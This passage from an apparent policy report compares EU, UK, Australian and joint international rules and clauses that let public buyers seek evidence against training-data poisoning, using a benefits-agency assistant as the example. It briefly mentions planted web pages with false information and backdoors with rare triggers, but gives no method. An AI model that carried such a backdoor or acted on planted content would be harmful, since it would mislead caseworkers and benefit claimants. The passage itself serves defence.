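Many developers seem to have published their summaries because enforcement was approaching. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four documents labelled as summaries, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft had answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three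 days before enforcement began. By 7 August the researchers had found 39 summaries, and they have since found 80. They believe another 46 models should have one but don't.

Quality has not improved as quickly. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the typical grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer named the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires it. Most used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, which would be easy to fix. Common Crawl's archives are public, so if a developer named the releases it used, anyone could search them for a suspicious page. Naming them would reveal nothing about the developer's own crawling or filters.

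The researchers also objected to wording such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. A buyer can't tell from this whether Microsoft used the method for the model in question. Buyers should look out for the same problem in answers about poisoning, because a statement like "We may use automated tools to detect manipulated content" would be true even if the developer had never run them.

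The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents developers before the regulator, so he is well placed to know. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, says the office is investigating whether developers have complied with the rules on summaries.

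Even strict enforcement would offer limited protection against poisoning. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but the Commission has said the office won't check whether a developer used specific content. The office might order OpenAI to list its main domains, but it would not search the training data for the page with the false appeal deadline.

### What developers must tell integrators and regulators

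The Act also requires developers to share some information privately. They must give firms that build products on their models, such as the integrator in the benefits agency example, documentation of the training data's type, provenance and curation. The AI Office can request a fuller version that includes how the developer obtained and selected the data and what it did to detect unsuitable sources. Planted pages could reasonably count as unsuitable sources, so the information on detecting them comes closest to evidence about poisoning of anything the Act requires about base models. Free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they are among the most advanced, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

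The benefits agency has no automatic right to this documentation, because it uses the finished assistant and doesn't build on the model. It can ask the integrator for a copy, but the developer may have supplied the documents in confidence. Before signing the contract, the agency should find out whether the integrator may pass them on.

An integrator that receives nothing useful from a model's developer can complain to the European Commission. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission announced a dedicated channel for firms that want to report the developers whose models they use, and promised them confidentiality. Without confidentiality, few integrators would want to report a company whose model their own product depends on. The Commission also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with developers, such as an engineer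 who knows that a developer skipped its filters.

These arrangements resemble a flow-down clause but have the advantage of applying directly to the developer. In the United States, GSA's clause does not cover a developer that never handles government data. In the EU, a developer must document its training data if it offers the model on the EU market, whoever the final customer is.

### The AI Act's duty to guard against poisoning

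Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be secure against attacks. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or the pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). Article 10 adds data governance rules on the origin of the data and how the supplier collected it.

Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Massa, Grech and Scicluna, of the law firm WH Partners, advise organisations not to treat the delay as a relaxation of the rules. This is sound advice for a public buyer, because a contract signed in 2026 could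 easily still be running in 2028. The agency can include the Article 15 duties in the contract now.

The benefits assistant may count as high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits. If it only summarises files and explains the rules, it could fall outside the list as a tool for preparatory work. That would be harder to argue if caseworkers relied on its answers to reject late appeals.

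If the assistant is high-risk, the main duty falls on the integrator, as the firm that supplies the system. The integrator can inspect and hash its own fine-tuning data, but it can't filter web pages that the developer collected before the two firms did business. The Act partly deals with this by requiring the integrator and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply. It doesn't specify how much information about training data is enough. A large developer could offer every customer the same standard terms, and a small integrator would have little power to get better ones.

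The integrator would itself assess whether a system like this meets the requirements. Regulators can later demand the integrator's documents and access to the training data, but an integrator can't hand over pre-training data it never had. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be, according to 高.

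### The EU's model clauses for public buyers

Public buyers can base these terms on model contractual clauses for buying AI. A group of procurement specialists working with the Commission published updated clauses in March 2025. One version, for high-risk systems, closely follows the Act's requirements, including those on data governance and cybersecurity, and a lighter version covers other systems. Using either is voluntary, but the clauses become binding once both sides sign a contract that includes them.

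The high-risk version would be the better starting point for the benefits agency, even if the assistant turns out not to be high-risk, because that version would create duties that the Act won't impose until December 2027. The clauses also provide for audits, which could let the agency check the integrator's records. But an audit of the integrator would reveal little about the base model unless the integrator's contract with the developer allowed someone to inspect the developer's records.

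The clauses are attached to a contract and leave subjects such as liability and payment to the main agreement. The agency would need to add its own terms on who pays for a replacement if the base model turns out to be poisoned, how quickly the integrator must report a problem, and who searches the developer's records.

### The UK's code and the ETSI standard

The UK's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI addresses web poisoning more directly than any EU requirement for base models. Developers who follow the code keep records that they can search after an attack.

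The code has 13 principles and distinguishes between requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should"). It requires developers to document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it, but only recommends recording the address of each page and the time of collection. A developer could therefore claim to follow the code while keeping records too general to show whether a particular page was in its data. A buyer that wants page-level records would need to require them in its contract.

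Two other provisions are useful to buyers. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they share, so that a cloud host can confirm that it received the right file. An organisation that deploys a poorly documented model must be able to justify its choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier was available. This gives the benefits agency a realistic way to deal with closed models, because it can accept a developer that won't describe its sources as long as it explains why.

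ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard is easier to cite in a tender than a national government's code, particularly outside the UK. Like the code, it is voluntary until a contract or a law refers to it.

The UK's procurement guidance is less specific. Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, advises central government buyers on asking bidders whether they used AI to write their tenders or will use it to deliver the service. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published the same month, lists data poisoning among the threats specific to AI. A department that wants evidence about a supplier's training data could cite the relevant provisions of the ETSI standard and require the developer, or an integrator that has seen the developer's records, to confirm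 that those records exist.

### Australia's standard and model clauses

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets digital policy for the federal government, published a technical standard for AI in July 2025. It covers AI systems from design to retirement, including how the data supply chain is managed. The standard is for government agencies, so it affects suppliers only through what the agencies ask of them.

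The agency also publishes model clauses for AI contracts, covering both sellers that use AI to provide a service and AI systems that an agency buys or commissions. Buyers choose the clauses that suit the purchase. An agency buying something like the benefits assistant could attach a schedule listing the records it expects for the integrator's fine-tuning data and, separately, for the base model. If the schedule didn't separate the two, the integrator could satisfy the clause with excellent records for the few thousand case summaries used in fine-tuning and none for the trillions of tokens used to train the base model.

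### The joint guidance on AI supply chains

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the broadest international text, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, in October. It is for organisations that develop or buy AI and covers threats including poisoned data, hidden backdoors and malicious code. In March 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US joined the centre in revising and expanding it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations* identifies the US partner as the NSA, which also led the May 2025 guidance recommending certifications for training data.

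*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance from the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre, divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. This helps buyers because a supplier can be strong in one area and weak in another.

According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), the main additions to the guidelines in March included recommendations to quarantine AI data and test it before full adoption. Quarantine means keeping new data apart from working systems until someone has checked it. Quarantine would suit the integrator's purchased case summaries. The integrator could hold them for a month, have staff read a sample, fine-tune a test copy of the model and look for odd behaviour. The delay would also give the seller time to report a problem.

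Quarantine is less effective for a base model, because the developer has trained on the data before the agency sees the model. The agency can test the model before giving caseworkers access, but an ordinary test would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Before training, a developer could quarantine newly crawled pages until moderators and researchers have had time to find the bad ones, similar to delaying a Wikipedia snapshot. This would work best on sites where somebody corrects malicious edits.

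The guidance also recommends threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack the system, and an incident response plan for the AI supply chain, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. For further reading it points to CycloneDX's bill of materials for machine learning, among other resources. A public buyer could turn these recommendations into questions for bidders:

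- Which datasets did you quarantine before use, for how long, and what tests did you run on them?
- Did your threat modelling include someone planting text on the open web?
- Can you provide a bill of materials that lists datasets as well as software?
- If someone reports a poisoned source, who searches the training records, and how soon will we hear the result?

A bidder doesn't have to answer any of these unless the tender requires it. The agencies let each organisation prioritise measures based on its own risk assessment. That is sensible for guidance aimed at everyone from small councils to defence ministries, but two suppliers could both claim to follow it and have done very different things about poisoning.

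### How the texts compare

Only the AI Act binds suppliers even without a contract, and its provision on poisoning is not yet in force. The other texts become binding when a buyer writes them into a contract.

| Text | What it covers on training data | Who gets the information | Does it name poisoning? | Who checks | Does it bind suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Main datasets, top domains, collection dates, models used to generate data | Everyone | No | The AI Office checks the form but doesn't look for specific content | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
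| EU documentation for integrators | Type and provenance of data, and how the developer curated it | Firms that build on the model; the AI Office gets more on request | No, but the AI Office can ask about unsuitable sources | The AI Office | Yes, with exemptions for many open-source models |
| AI Act rules for high-risk systems | Origin of data and protection against manipulation | Regulators, on request | Yes | The supplier assesses itself; national authorities can investigate | From December 2027 at the earliest |
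| EU model clauses | Data governance and cybersecurity, based on the Act | The public buyer | The high-risk version follows the Act's cybersecurity rules | The buyer, through audits | Only in a signed contract |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Sources and use of public data; page addresses and times recommended | The developer keeps the records and should share documentation with operators | Yes | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it | Only if a contract or law refers to them |
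| Australian standard and model clauses | Management of the data supply chain; each contract sets the details | The agency | Depends on the contract | The agency | Only through a contract |
| Joint supply chain guidance | Quarantine and testing of data | Each organisation decides | Yes | Nobody | Only if a contract includes it |
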